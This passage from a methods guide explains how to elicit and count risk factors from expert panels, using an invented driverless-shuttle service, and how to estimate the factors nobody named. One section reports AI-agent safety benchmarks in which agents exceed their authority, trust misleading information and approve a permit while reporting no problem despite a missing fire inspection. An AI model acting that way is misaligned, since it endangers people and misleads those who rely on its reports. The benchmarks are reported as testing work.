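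But the interviews can't show how common any of these views are, because the questions changed gradually during the project and the interviewer didn't always word them the same way. If an expert didn't mention inequality, the conversation may just have turned to other topics. The write-up therefore uses rough terms such as "many respondents" and "a smaller handful".

Saeri and colleagues did almost the reverse. They ran a three-round Delphi study in which experts rated the 24 risks on the list, gave reasons, and could change their ratings after reading what others had written. For each risk in their field, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity. This produced figures that 17 conversations could not have supplied, such as a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study also measured how little the experts agreed. Only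 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, among their top three concerns, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random.

Those ratings cover only the 24 risks that the researchers supplied. The list came from an earlier review, which had sorted most of 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 groups. It was therefore unlikely to include dangers that nobody had published, which were the kind the interviewer in the other study hoped to find. The experts also had to rate the risk to the welfare of AI systems on a scale that described harm to people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues had asked for comments as well as numbers, so they learned from several experts that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. They left that risk out of their main charts.

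A survey can combine the formats. In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office put 25 of its own ideas for a greener city on a website, where residents chose between random pairs and could add ideas. Salganik, who helped to design the system, reports that 1,436 people took part and contributed 464 new ideas, and that eight of the ten best-scoring ideas came from residents. If the office approved most of the new ideas, residents supplied about 95% of the pool, so the office's own ideas, with two of the top ten, did better than their share. But if the city had used only its original list, it would have missed the other eight.

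A team with twelve experts can ask each one the open question first and show them a list later in the same interview, so it doesn't need a website. The order matters because experts who have seen the list can't set it aside when they answer the open question.

### Alone or in a group

Bringing all twelve experts together for an afternoon would save interviewing time, but they might name fewer risk factors than they would separately. Psychologists have often compared the two approaches, and in an early experiment, people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas produced about twice as many as the same number of people brainstorming together.

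Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why brainstorming in groups reduces productivity. One possible reason was that people make less effort when they share the credit. In the first experiment, some participants expected the researchers to assess each person's ideas, and others expected them to assess the group as a whole. People produced more when they expected to be assessed individually, but whether they worked alone or together still made a large difference.

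Another possible reason was fear of criticism. It reduced the number of ideas from people working alone, but in the third experiment its effect on groups didn't differ in the way this explanation implies.

The remaining explanation was that only one person in a group can talk at a time. In the fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe had people sit in separate rooms and made some of them wait to speak until nobody else in their group was talking. This waiting accounted for most of the loss. In an afternoon meeting of twelve experts, each would spend most of the time holding on to their thoughts while others spoke.

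In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl report that even the most successful remedies only helped people in groups produce as many ideas as they would have alone. They also describe an "illusion of group effectivity", which helps explain why people still believe in group sessions.

These experiments were about producing ideas in general, and having more ideas doesn't guarantee better ones. Finding risk factors may also depend more on experts sharing their knowledge. For example, an operator and a designer are more likely to connect the old video with the three-second window if each learns what the other knows.

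The experts don't have to meet for that. After the interviews, the team can send everyone the merged list without names and ask what they would add or combine. For example, the designer might read "delayed video", remember the three seconds and write back. This feedback step comes from the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues chose partly because anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with others or defer to senior people. The step takes each expert perhaps 15 minutes. The team should keep the original answers because the list will influence the second set.

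### A script for the interview

The script below takes an hour and puts free recall before any prompting. It needs a live interviewer. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that people who answer open questions on their own may give irrelevant answers or none, because nobody is there to explain the wording. Krosnick cites an experiment in which answers became substantially more accurate when interviewers were free to clarify what a question meant. For the shuttles, the interviewer may explain "serious injury" but shouldn't give an accident as an example, since that would suggest an answer.

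The script also includes a question about a real event. Before the German election of 2013, researchers asked people who didn't intend to vote what their most important reason was, and afterwards they asked a separate sample of people who hadn't voted. Silber and colleagues found that 10% of the first group and 26.5% of the second gave a specific circumstance, such as illness or lack of time. Complaints about selfish politicians and parties fell from 30.4% to 10.5%. Part of this is to be expected, since people can't foresee an illness. But an expert looking ahead may similarly give a general answer, such as "complacency", and remember that the sun was shining on the operator's screen only when thinking of a particular morning. The question about a real event comes after the free recall so that one vivid incident doesn't crowd out everything else.

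Interviewers should write down the expert's own words and sort the answers into categories later. The American election survey used a scheme with nearly 600 categories, and Chang and colleagues report that different coders put identical answers into different ones. The notes should also mark whether each factor came up in answer to the main question, after "anything else?" or only after a prompt. An expert who agrees that a factor matters after the interviewer mentions it gives much weaker evidence of their priorities than one who names it unprompted.

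The script is worth testing on one or two people outside the panel, with each thinking aloud as they answer. Krosnick describes thinking aloud as a way to find out how people understand a question. If a test person mentions scraped wheels, the wording about death and serious injury hasn't worked.

1. **Introduction (5 minutes).** Hand over one page that describes the route, the shuttles and the planned safeguards, without naming any dangers. Explain that the notes won't include the expert's name. "Please answer from your own experience, even if you think others in your field would disagree."

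2. **Main question (10 minutes).** "Suppose the six shuttles run for five years with only the safeguards on this page. Which three to five conditions would be most likely to contribute to a death or a serious injury?" Then stay quiet, even if the silence is uncomfortable. When the expert has finished, ask for the answers in order of likelihood.

3. **The rest (5 minutes).** "What would have come next?" Then repeat "Anything else?" until the expert says no.

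4. **From factor to harm (15 minutes).** Take the answers to the main question one at a time. "How would this lead to someone getting hurt? Who would be doing what, and what would happen next?"

5. **A real event (5 minutes).** "Think of the last time something nearly went wrong on a service like this. What happened?"

6. **Prompts (10 minutes).** Read the same prompts to everyone, in the same order, and allow time after each. "What could happen if a command never arrives? If two shuttles need help at once? Where the route crosses the tram line? In the depot at night? After a repair or a software update?"

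7. **Second thoughts (5 minutes).** Show the expert everything they have named. "Would you now change your first three to five? Which of all these would be easiest to prevent?" Record any changes next to the original answers without replacing them.

8. **Who is missing (5 minutes).** "Who would disagree with you about this, and who knows something about the service that you don't?"

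## Turning the named factors into risk scenarios

After the interviews, the shuttle team has twelve sets of notes, in which experts often describe the same danger in different words. The team has to decide which answers belong together, and then work out how each factor could lead to a death or an injury. This takes many small judgements, so the team should keep the original answers in case it wants to revise a judgement later.

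### Merging the answers

The team copies each answer to the main question onto a separate card, in the expert's own words. It adds a number in place of the expert's name, and the expert's explanation of how the factor would lead to harm. The explanation is needed because short answers can be ambiguous. Suppose a remote operator and the tram driver both say "signal problems". The operator means the mobile connection, which drops out under a railway bridge, while the driver means the signal at the crossing, which sometimes stays dark. Without the explanations, the team would probably merge the two cards and treat these as one factor.

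A practical rule is to merge two answers if the same events would lead to harm and the same safeguard would prevent it. "Laggy cameras" and "video delay" clearly meet both conditions. "The operator is on the phone" and "two shuttles call at once" are both about attention, but banning phones wouldn't help when two shuttles call, so they stay separate.

Two people should sort the cards without seeing each other's piles, then list every pair of answers that only one of them put together. Each pair is a doubtful merge. In the shuttle interviews, one sorter puts two answers about "glare" in the same pile. The other keeps them apart, having noticed that a maintainer meant sun shining into a shuttle's camera, while an operator meant sun on the control-room screen. The notes show that the second sorter is right, so the answers stay separate.

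They also disagree about the connection, which is harder to settle. One sorter has a single pile for it, and the other has separate piles for delay and loss. If the video is late, the operator may send a wrong "proceed", whereas if the connection is lost, the operator can't send anything and the shuttle stays wherever it stopped. By the rule above, these are two factors, but two of the nine experts who mentioned the connection said only that it was "bad", which could mean either. The team decides to count one factor, "delayed or lost connection", and write two scenarios for it. It also records the disagreement so that it can split the factor later.

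The sorters should settle disagreements by going back to the notes or asking the expert again. If they just negotiate, they may trade concessions, or the junior one may give in.

Researchers disagree about whether to also measure how often the sorters agree. According to *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), many guides recommend it, and it can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate, but some researchers consider it inappropriate or unnecessary. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) also describes the issue as much debated.

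A simple percentage would mislead the shuttle team. Its 52 answers form 1,326 pairs, and only 83 of them end up in the same pile, so a sorter who merged nothing would still agree with the final list on 94% of the pairs. Some statistics correct for this, but *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* argues that a team risks an illusion of rigour if it uses them only to compare its own members. The list of doubtful merges is more useful than any score because the team can act on it.

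### What the twelve experts named

In this invented example, six experts named five factors each, four named four, and two named three. The team merged these 52 mentions into 20 distinct factors.

| Experts who named it | Risk factors |
|---|---|
| 9 | Delayed or lost connection |
| 6 | Operator overloaded by several shuttles |
| 5 | People stepping out in front of a shuttle |
| 4 | Dirty or dazzled cameras |
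| 3 | Hard braking for harmless objects; operator sending "proceed" without checking the video; ice or heavy rain; tired or distracted operator |
| 2 | Worn brakes or tyres; faulty software update; parked vehicles hiding people; passengers caught in the doors |
| 1 | Shuttle too quiet for blind people to hear; low sun on the operator's screen; faulty tram signal; mistakes at shift handover; roadworks missing from the map; market stalls narrowing the lane; fire crews not knowing how to move a shuttle; pressure to keep to the timetable |

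The table includes only answers to the main question. The interviewer later asked every expert what could happen if two shuttles needed help at once. If the team had counted those replies, all twelve experts might have been listed as naming overload.

The team also counts each expert only once per subject, however often the expert mentions it. Tener and Lanir (2023), in *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, counted mentions instead. They interviewed 14 specialists in remote vehicle operation, with about 20 years' experience on average, about when a driverless vehicle would need human help. They sorted the answers into eight categories, such as road obstacles and weather, and then into subcategories. Ordinary technical problems got 15 mentions from the 14 specialists, so at least one specialist must have been counted more than once.

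Their results also show why counting mentions doesn't measure risk. Among road obstacles, stationary objects got ten mentions and humans got one, though a cardboard box in the road is clearly not ten times as dangerous as a person. The specialists were probably thinking about when a vehicle gets stuck. A vehicle behind a box may need help, while one waiting for a pedestrian usually doesn't.

The shuttle team asked about deaths and serious injuries, so its counts should be closer to risk. But the counts still include only the factors that the experts thought of. An expert who names delayed video adds one mention, whether they think it will cause most of the deaths or name it as an afterthought.

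The counts also depend on which experts the team chose and how it merged their answers. Three of the twelve experts are remote operators, who know from experience what it is like when several vehicles call. With six operators on the panel, overload might have come first. Of the nine experts who named the connection, four described delay, three described loss, and two didn't say which. If the team had counted delay and loss separately and set the two vague answers aside, overload would have topped the list with six mentions.

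For the same reasons, the team shouldn't drop the eight factors that only one expert named. A factor can't get more mentions than there are people on the panel who know about it. The quiet shuttle, which perhaps only the trainer would think of, would probably get one mention even if it were the greatest danger on the route. Some of the eight will be mistaken or trivial, but the team can usually check with a phone call. The tram company, for example, will know whether its signal goes dark. Factors named only once are also the main input for estimating how many factors nobody named.

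### A scenario for the overloaded operator

The six experts who named overload were the three remote operators, both incident investigators and the manager. None of them described a complete accident. One operator said, "When two call at once, you answer the second one from memory." An investigator pointed out that whatever stops one vehicle tends to stop the others too. The manager confirmed that the budget allows for one operator per shift.

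An analyst has to turn these remarks into a sequence of events, and a fixed set of fields makes it harder to skip a step. Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2022), in *A Helping Human Hand*, used a similar approach to catalogue 74 situations in which automated public transport might involve a remote operator. They drew on interviews, observation of control rooms and video of real traffic, and recorded the cause, event, consequence, and people and systems involved in each situation. They wrote "undefined cause" when they didn't know the cause, which is good practice.

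But these fields leave out a lot. In one entry, fatigue, stress or distraction keeps the operator from paying attention, so the operator can't supervise the vehicles. The entry doesn't include what the operator fails to see or why nothing else prevents an accident. Kettwich and colleagues cover sick and distracted operators, but none of their entries has several vehicles requesting help at the same time.

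The analyst writes this scenario for the shuttles. On a windy market morning, plastic sheeting blows off the stalls and into the road. Three shuttles stop for it within a few seconds of each other and send the operator requests for help. The operator looks at all three pictures, sees nobody nearby, and deals with two of the shuttles. By the time the operator turns to the third, 26 seconds have passed. The operator remembers an empty road and sends "proceed" without looking again. Meanwhile, a man has walked into the lane to pick up the sheeting, and the shuttle moves off and hits him.

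The analyst then records where each part came from:

| Field | From the interviews | Added by the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | One operator supervises all six shuttles | It is a windy market morning |
| Trigger | Several shuttles need help at once, for the same reason | The reason is plastic sheeting, and it stops three shuttles |
| Who acts on what information | The operator answers a later call from memory | The memory is 26 seconds old, and a man has entered the lane since |
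| Failed safeguard | The operator skips the required check of the video | The shuttle's own software doesn't stop for the man |
| Loss | None of the six experts got this far | The man dies or is injured (L-1) |
| What a test would show | Nothing | Operators send "proceed" into an occupied lane more often when three shuttles call than when one does |

The analyst supplied more than half of the scenario. Without the last column, a reader might think six experts had predicted this accident. The team can also use the column to see what it still has to check.

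There is good evidence for the trigger, which is that one outside event can make many vehicles ask for human help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. That day the requests built up into a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't mention any injuries.

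The number of shuttles isn't enough to explain the overload. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated vehicles and picked out the ones that might need help. They did best with five to seven, so six shuttles should be manageable. But the participants only had to watch, and handed any vehicle that needed help to someone else. The shuttle operator also has to answer calls, which the study didn't test, so the scenario needs to include a burst of calls.

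The 26 seconds is a rough estimate. Participants in Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) took an average of 13 seconds to respond, and the analyst assumed the same time for each of the two earlier calls. A person can walk about 36 metres in 26 seconds, so the man could have been out of the picture by the time the operator looked. A faster network wouldn't have saved him, so the team needs separate scenarios for overload and delayed video, even though both end with a wrong "proceed".

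The weakest part of the scenario is the shuttle's software, because none of the experts explained why the shuttle wouldn't stop for a man directly in front of it, and the analyst doesn't know either. So the team asks the supplier. If the supplier can show that the shuttle would always stop, the scenario ends without a loss, and the team can drop it. If the supplier discloses the three-second window, the team can add it to its list of 20 factors.

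The last field turns the scenario into a prediction the team can test. In a simulator, the team could have operators answer one, two or three calls at a time, and put a person in the lane after the operator's first look. The team would count how often operators still send "proceed", and how often they leave a shuttle standing in front of a clear road, which an operator afraid of making a mistake may do instead. If three calls produce no more errors than one, the scenario is probably wrong about the operator.

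Writing the prediction down before the test is worthwhile because plausible predictions about operators can fail. In the simulator study by Bogg and Birrell (2026), *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, the screen normally showed an amber border around a vehicle's picture when the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. The researchers sometimes left the border out and expected people to overlook more of the vehicles that needed help. Instead, people stepped in more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help.

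### What 13 local experts produced in two hours

A team can collect scenarios much faster if it accepts less detail. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had worked for three to nine years at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, the site of an automated shuttle project. The interviewees came from traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling.

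The researchers met the participants in two groups, of seven and six people, for about an hour each. They first presented the planned route and the problems that automated vehicles have had elsewhere. The participants then described situations that could be difficult for a shuttle, wrote them on sticky notes and placed the notes on a map of the site. This produced 105 scenarios, including a stag jumping over a fence into the road, carpet rolls blocking the way, and a forklift driving on the wrong side.

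Most of the 105 Birmingham scenarios would fill only the trigger field in the shuttle team's table. Medojevic and colleagues recorded who or what was involved, the road layout, and whether the shuttle would have trouble perceiving the situation, manoeuvring or deciding what to do. Only 18 of the 105 involved just one of these difficulties. The researchers didn't record what a remote operator would see, which safeguard would fail or what the loss would be. That was reasonable because they wanted to inform the design of the operator's workstation, but it means that the 105 scenarios don't give five times as much information about risk as the 20 factors from the shuttle interviews.

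It is also hard to know how much the prompts shaped the scenarios. The interview guide included prompts about animals and objects, other road users, weather and road conditions, and anything else. Three of the researchers' four scenario types (animals, objects and road users) were already in the guide.

The researchers had not found the fourth type, which they called "local control", in existing catalogues. The centre's staff often change the road layout or redirect traffic during events, and they suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport. The shuttles have no direct link to these staff, so a shuttle or its remote operator would have to interpret a temporary sign or a marshal's gestures. A specialist in automated driving who had never worked at the site would have had little chance of naming this factor.

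The study has two weaknesses that the shuttle team can avoid. The first author extracted the 105 scenarios alone, so nobody knows how many of them a second person would have merged. The researchers also didn't check whether new scenarios were still appearing when the sessions ended.

### Expanding a few scenarios by machine

Once a team has a few good scenarios, a language model can write hundreds more like them. Researchers already do this to test AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

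*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) started with a list of 16 ways an agent could behave unsafely, such as trusting misleading information or exceeding its authority. For each one, human experts wrote a specification and seven complete example scenarios (seeds). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then generated 100 candidates per category from these. A second model scored the candidates, and a selection procedure kept 60 per category, limiting how many could come from similar settings or use similar tools. With the seeds, that made 67 scenarios per category and 1,072 in total, of which experts had written only 112.

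In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but in the original records the fire inspection is still outstanding. A user keeps urging the agent to hurry. In the run that Jia and colleagues describe, the agent looked at the records, reported no problem and approved the permit. They tested 12 agents on the whole set of scenarios, and on average the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. The rate was below 10% for two agents and above 80% for another, so the scenarios distinguish between agents.

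However, this procedure can't produce a seventeenth category. The model writes each candidate to fit one of the 16 specifications, and the filter removes candidates that stray too far from them. Two people then checked a sample of 160 generated scenarios. One of their three criteria was whether the scenario matched its assigned category, so they would have had to mark down any new kind of failure the model invented. In 95.9% of their judgements, the scenario was at least acceptable on all three criteria. That is evidence that the scenarios are well made, but it can't show whether 16 categories are enough. Jia and colleagues accept that their scenarios can't cover every failure that could happen in real use.

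The same limit applies when people who know the work judge the results. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a model to generate 8,356 scenarios about AI agents in the workplace, and 45 workers each rated ten that concerned their own job. The average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5. This rating doesn't measure what the model left out, because the workers rated only scenarios it had already written.

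Variants are still useful, particularly if they differ from the original in only one respect. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) expanded 157 records of agents at work into 1,249 test items by changing one property at a time, such as how many people an action affects or whether anyone can undo it, while keeping the task as similar as possible. When people could no longer review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that the agents had previously handled safely became unsafe. Testing only the original cases wouldn't have shown how much depended on that review.

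The shuttle team could expand its overload scenario in the same way. A model could change the number of calls from three to two or four, replace the wind with heavy rain, or put a new operator on the shift. The simulator might show that operators cope with two calls but not with three, and the town would then know when it needs a second operator. But every variant would still be about an operator with too many calls. None would include a battery fire in the depot, because nobody wrote a seed about the depot. The team could ask the model which kinds of danger its list lacks, but that would be a separate search, and the team would have to check those answers too.

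## Estimating how many risk factors nobody named

The twelve experts in the invented example named 20 risk factors for the shuttles, and the team wants to know how many they missed. It can't count factors that nobody named, but it can roughly estimate their number from how often the experts named the same ones. If each factor had come from at least three experts, similar experts could probably think of few others. But eight of the 20 came from only one expert each. The team would have missed any of those eight if that one expert had been absent, so it probably missed others by chance.

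Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many animals live in an area, and their formulas need only a pocket calculator. The estimates are rough, and for risk factors they are usually too low.

### How likely a panel is to name a factor

Suppose that a proportion p of all suitable experts would name a particular factor in answer to the capped question. The chance that one expert, picked at random, doesn't name it is 1 − p. If n experts answer independently, the chance that none of them names it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

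> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30% of experts would name a factor, the chance that all ten experts on a panel leave it out is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the panel has about a 97% chance of naming it. If only 5% of experts would name the factor, the panel's chance of naming it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Share of experts who would name the factor | Chance that a panel of ten names it | Chance that a panel of twelve names it | Experts needed for a 95% chance |
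|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.98% | 5 |
| 30% | 97% | 99% | 9 |
| 20% | 89% | 93% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 72% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 11% | 299 |

A panel of twelve experts is large enough to identify common risk factors but far too small to find all the rare ones, and a system may have many of those. If 5% of experts would name each of 20 rare factors, the panel would on average name about nine of them and miss eleven. Most of those nine would have only one mention, so the number of factors mentioned once is a clue to how many were never mentioned.

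The team can use the formula for planning, but not for estimating how many factors it has missed, because nobody knows p for a factor that hasn't come up. The team needs the counts from its own interviews to make that estimate.

### Counting the factors with one or two mentions

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses only the number of factors that exactly one expert named (f₁) and the number that exactly two named (f₂):

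> estimated total = factors named + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Of the 20 factors on the shuttle list, eight have one mention and four have two. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so about eight factors are missing. Coverage, the share of the relevant factors that the panel found, would be 20 out of 28, or 71%.

To derive the formula, suppose each of the rarer factors gets m mentions on average from panels like this one, and chance decides how many it gets from this particular panel. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the ratio of factors with one mention to factors with two is 2/m. The ratio of factors with no mentions to factors with one is 1/m, which is half as large. In the shuttle data, the first ratio is 2, so the second should be 1. That means there should be as many factors with no mentions as with one, which is eight.

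In reality, the rarer factors won't all have the same m. Some will be so obscure that almost no panel would mention them. These increase the number of missing factors but barely change the number mentioned once or twice. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound, and the team should read its result as "probably at least eight".

The estimate also depends heavily on how the team merged the answers. If it had merged "roadworks missing from the map" and "market stalls narrowing the lane" into "changes to the road", there would be 19 factors, with six named once and five named twice. The estimate would then be 19 + 36/10, or about 23, with only four missing. If it had instead split "worn brakes or tyres", because one expert meant brakes and the other meant tyres, the estimate would be 21 + 100/6, or about 38, with 17 missing. Either decision would be reasonable, so the team should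 recalculate the estimate for each doubtful merge and report the range.

The related Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next mention will be new. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It is f₁ divided by the total number of mentions, which for the shuttles is 8/52, or about 15%. If the 52 answer cards were shuffled and turned over one at a time, the last card would show a new factor only if no other card had the same one, which is true of eight of the 52. The first answer from a thirteenth expert would be in much the same position as that last card, so it would have about the same chance of being new.

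The experts gave 4.3 answers each on average, so another interview would add about 0.67 new factors. The team can compare that with the cost of an interview.

The 85% means that most of what another expert said would already be on the list. It doesn't mean that the list is 85% complete. Experts seldom mention the missing factors, so there can be many of them.

### Splitting the panel in two

Capture–recapture gets its name from wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half of the animals in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. Fewster (2015), in *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture*, describes the aim as using the recaptures to draw conclusions about the animals that nobody caught.

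For the shuttles, the team divides the twelve experts at random into two panels of six. One panel named 14 factors and the other named 13, with seven in common, which accounts for all 20. The first panel therefore named seven of the second panel's 13, or 54%. If it also named 54% of all the factors there are, the total is 14 divided by 0.54, or 26. The formula is:

> estimated total = factors named by the first panel × factors named by the second / factors named by both

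This gives 14 × 13 / 7 = 26, so about six factors are missing, compared with eight according to Chao1.

The two estimates differ partly because of luck. There are 462 ways to divide twelve people into two panels of six. Given how many experts named each factor, the panels would have about nine factors in common on average, which would give an estimate of about 23. The split that gave seven common factors was unusual. A team that uses this method should repeat the split many times on a computer and average the results.

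The other reason is that capture–recapture treats every factor as equally easy to name. Nine experts named the connection, so both panels were certain to include it, however many obscure factors remain. Suppose the four most popular factors all came up in both panels, and the team sets them aside. That leaves ten factors in one panel and nine in the other, with three in common. The estimate for the rest is 30, and adding back the four popular factors raises the total from 26 to 34, although the experts' answers haven't changed. Chao1 is the better guide here because it counts the popular factors only towards the 20 that the experts named, so they can't lower its estimate of how many went unnamed.

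Real interviews show the same problem. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, collected 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, holidays or scary things. When they applied capture–recapture to the first two people's lists of fruits, they got an estimate of 45 fruits, but the full group of 33 people named 62. A model that allowed some fruits to be easier to think of than others gave an estimate of 73.

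The choice of model can matter much more than that. When 63 people were asked to name fabrics, they named 143 kinds. Weller and colleagues estimated a total of 210 by fitting a curve to how quickly new fabrics appeared, but 753 using a capture–recapture model that allowed for some fabrics being easier to name than others. A safety team that calculated only the lower estimate would not know that the total could be as high as the other.

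### A test with two defence contractors

Two teams that analyse the same system separately provide a more natural pair of lists than one panel split in half. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes two contractors competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and looked for hazards with HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Each spent about 350 hours on three early safety tasks, including drawing up a preliminary list of hazards.

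An independent safety auditor matched the two lists halfway through the assessment. A different auditor, who hadn't seen the first results, matched the lists again at the end.

| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found by the two together | 56 | 46 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of the total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

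The halfway figures leave out some optional extras that the ministry later abandoned. By the end, each contractor had found an estimated 85% to 88% of the hazards, and together they had found nearly all of them. But each had missed five or six that the other had listed. Some of these omissions look surprising for experienced safety engineers. One contractor missed inadequate ventilation, and the other missed excessive vibration.

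The estimated total fell by 20 between the two comparisons. Caseley and colleagues suggest that it fell because the contractors' work had matured, which is plausible, since one list had shrunk and the other had grown. But the change of auditor may have contributed, because matching hazards takes judgement. For example, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals separately. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimate would have been 55 instead of 47, and about four hazards would have been missing from both lists instead of one.

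Caseley and colleagues also cite the two teams' shared standard and similar qualifications as reasons for confidence in the comparison. These similarities make the comparison of the contractors fairer, but they make the estimated total less reliable, because teams that use the same standard and similar checklists will tend to find the same hazards and overlook the same ones.

Accident reports provide a check that doesn't depend on overlap. Caseley and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which Suokas compared hazard analyses with accident reports and found that HAZOP had identified 71% of the hazards in those reports. This check is still incomplete, because some hazards never cause an accident during a system's life.

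### Why the estimates are usually too low

In a textbook chapter on counting animals, Krebs (2021) warns that capture–recapture is accurate only under very restrictive assumptions. Limiting how many risk factors each expert can name violates several of them.

Independence is the most obvious of these assumptions. Suppose there are really 40 risk factors, but all twelve experts have taken the same training course and name only factors from the 20 it covers. If the two panels again name 14 and 13, they will have about 9.1 in common on average, because both are choosing from the same 20. The estimate is then 14 × 13 / 9.1 = 20, which is the number of factors in the course. The team would believe it had missed only two factors when it had missed 22. Adding more experts from the same course would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 20.

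The cap has a similar effect because it lowers p for all but the most popular factors. If half of all experts know about frost on the cameras but only 5% would put it in their top five, the cap cuts the chance that a panel of twelve names it from almost 100% to 46%. The cap barely lowers p for a popular factor such as delayed video, so the experts' lists are more alike than their knowledge is.

Weller and colleagues tested the simplest capture–recapture model, in which every item is equally easy to name, and it fitted none of their 28 sets of interviews. They conclude that the calculation behind the table at the start of this section can mislead by giving too few interviews. That slightly overstates the problem, because the formula works for a single factor if the experts are independent and the team knows p. But a team that wants every factor on a long list does need more interviews than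 the table suggests. Fourteen experts have a 96% chance of naming any one factor that 20% of experts would name. If there are 20 such factors and the chances are independent, the panel will still miss at least one about 59% of the time.

A factor that no expert can see has a p of zero, so the formula gives a panel of any size zero chance of naming it. Such factors also don't appear in the mentions or the overlap, so none of the estimates can include them. The "eight missing" are factors that experts like these might have named on another day. The first row of the STPA table includes a shuttle stranded on the tram line because a "proceed" never came, and that factor may not be among the eight.

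Experts also differ, so the gain from one more interview depends on who is interviewed. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, Chin-Jung Chao studied this with 24 experts in diagnosis, debugging or interpretation. (Chao was an industrial engineer at Purdue University, not the statistician behind Chao1.) The experts' cognitive abilities significantly affected the percentage of their knowledge that Chao could obtain. Experience isn't a reliable guide to who will contribute most. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

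Suppose half of all designers would name the shuttle software's three-second window, and nobody else knows about it. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the panel's two designers would name it. Adding a third designer would raise that to 88%, but adding ten more remote operators wouldn't change it.

A varied panel helps with this, but it can also make the estimates too high. In the simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017), researchers who chose sources for the new information they offered needed fewer sources than researchers who chose at random. But fewer ideas then come up more than once, and both Chao1 and capture–recapture depend on repetition. The quiet shuttle, for example, was mentioned only once partly because of how the team chose the panel. If the team put all the operators in one half and all the designers in the other, the overlap would also be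 small and the estimate could be too high. Splitting the panel at random reduces that problem.

### What saturation shows

Many researchers avoid these calculations and stop interviewing at saturation, when new interviews add few or no new ideas. Weller and colleagues defined saturation as the point where one more person would be expected to add less than one new item. When people listed everything they could think of, reaching that point took a median of 75 interviews, ranging from 15 to 194 depending on the topic.

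When they cut every list to at most three answers, the median fell to 16 interviews, but the shorter lists missed many items. For example, in the shortened fruit lists, the first ten people named 15 different fruits and the next ten added none. A researcher would have stopped there because the list seemed saturated, yet the complete lists from the same 20 people contained 59 fruits.

By this definition, the shuttle panel has also reached saturation, because the next interview would add about 0.67 new factors, which is less than one. The Chao1 estimate, however, is that at least eight factors are still missing. Both figures can be right, because saturation means only that another interview of the same kind would add little. That can happen because the list is nearly complete or because the question allows few answers.

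The saturation point can also vary widely between similar groups. Two groups, of 24 and 23 people, wrote down all the holidays they could think of. Weller and colleagues estimated that the first would reach saturation after 17 interviews and the second after 87.

In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard reviewed the research on how many interviews are enough and recommended nine to find the main themes and 24 to understand what those themes mean. The first number doesn't justify a safety panel of twelve, because the main themes are the factors that many people mention, and a danger that only one expert knows about can still kill someone. Van Rijnsoever found that the number of interviews needed depends more on how likely each idea is to come up than on how many ideas there are. A cap lowers that likelihood for most factors, so a guideline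 from uncapped interviews doesn't apply to capped ones.

Weller and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of capturing salient items, those that at least 20% of people mention. Ten people who listed everything they could think of together named 95% of these items. When each person gave at most three answers, ten people named 53% and twenty named 68%.

A result near 95% was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose the salient items from the first 20 interviews, and the ten people were among those 20. An item that exactly four of 20 people mention has a 96% chance of appearing in a random ten of their lists. The fall to 53% is more informative. It is partly due to the limit on answers, since ten people with three answers each can't name more than 30 items, and one topic had 52 salient ones. But coverage also fell for topics with fewer salient items. For scary things, the topic closest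 to risk factors, ten people with three answers each named only seven of the 11 salient items.

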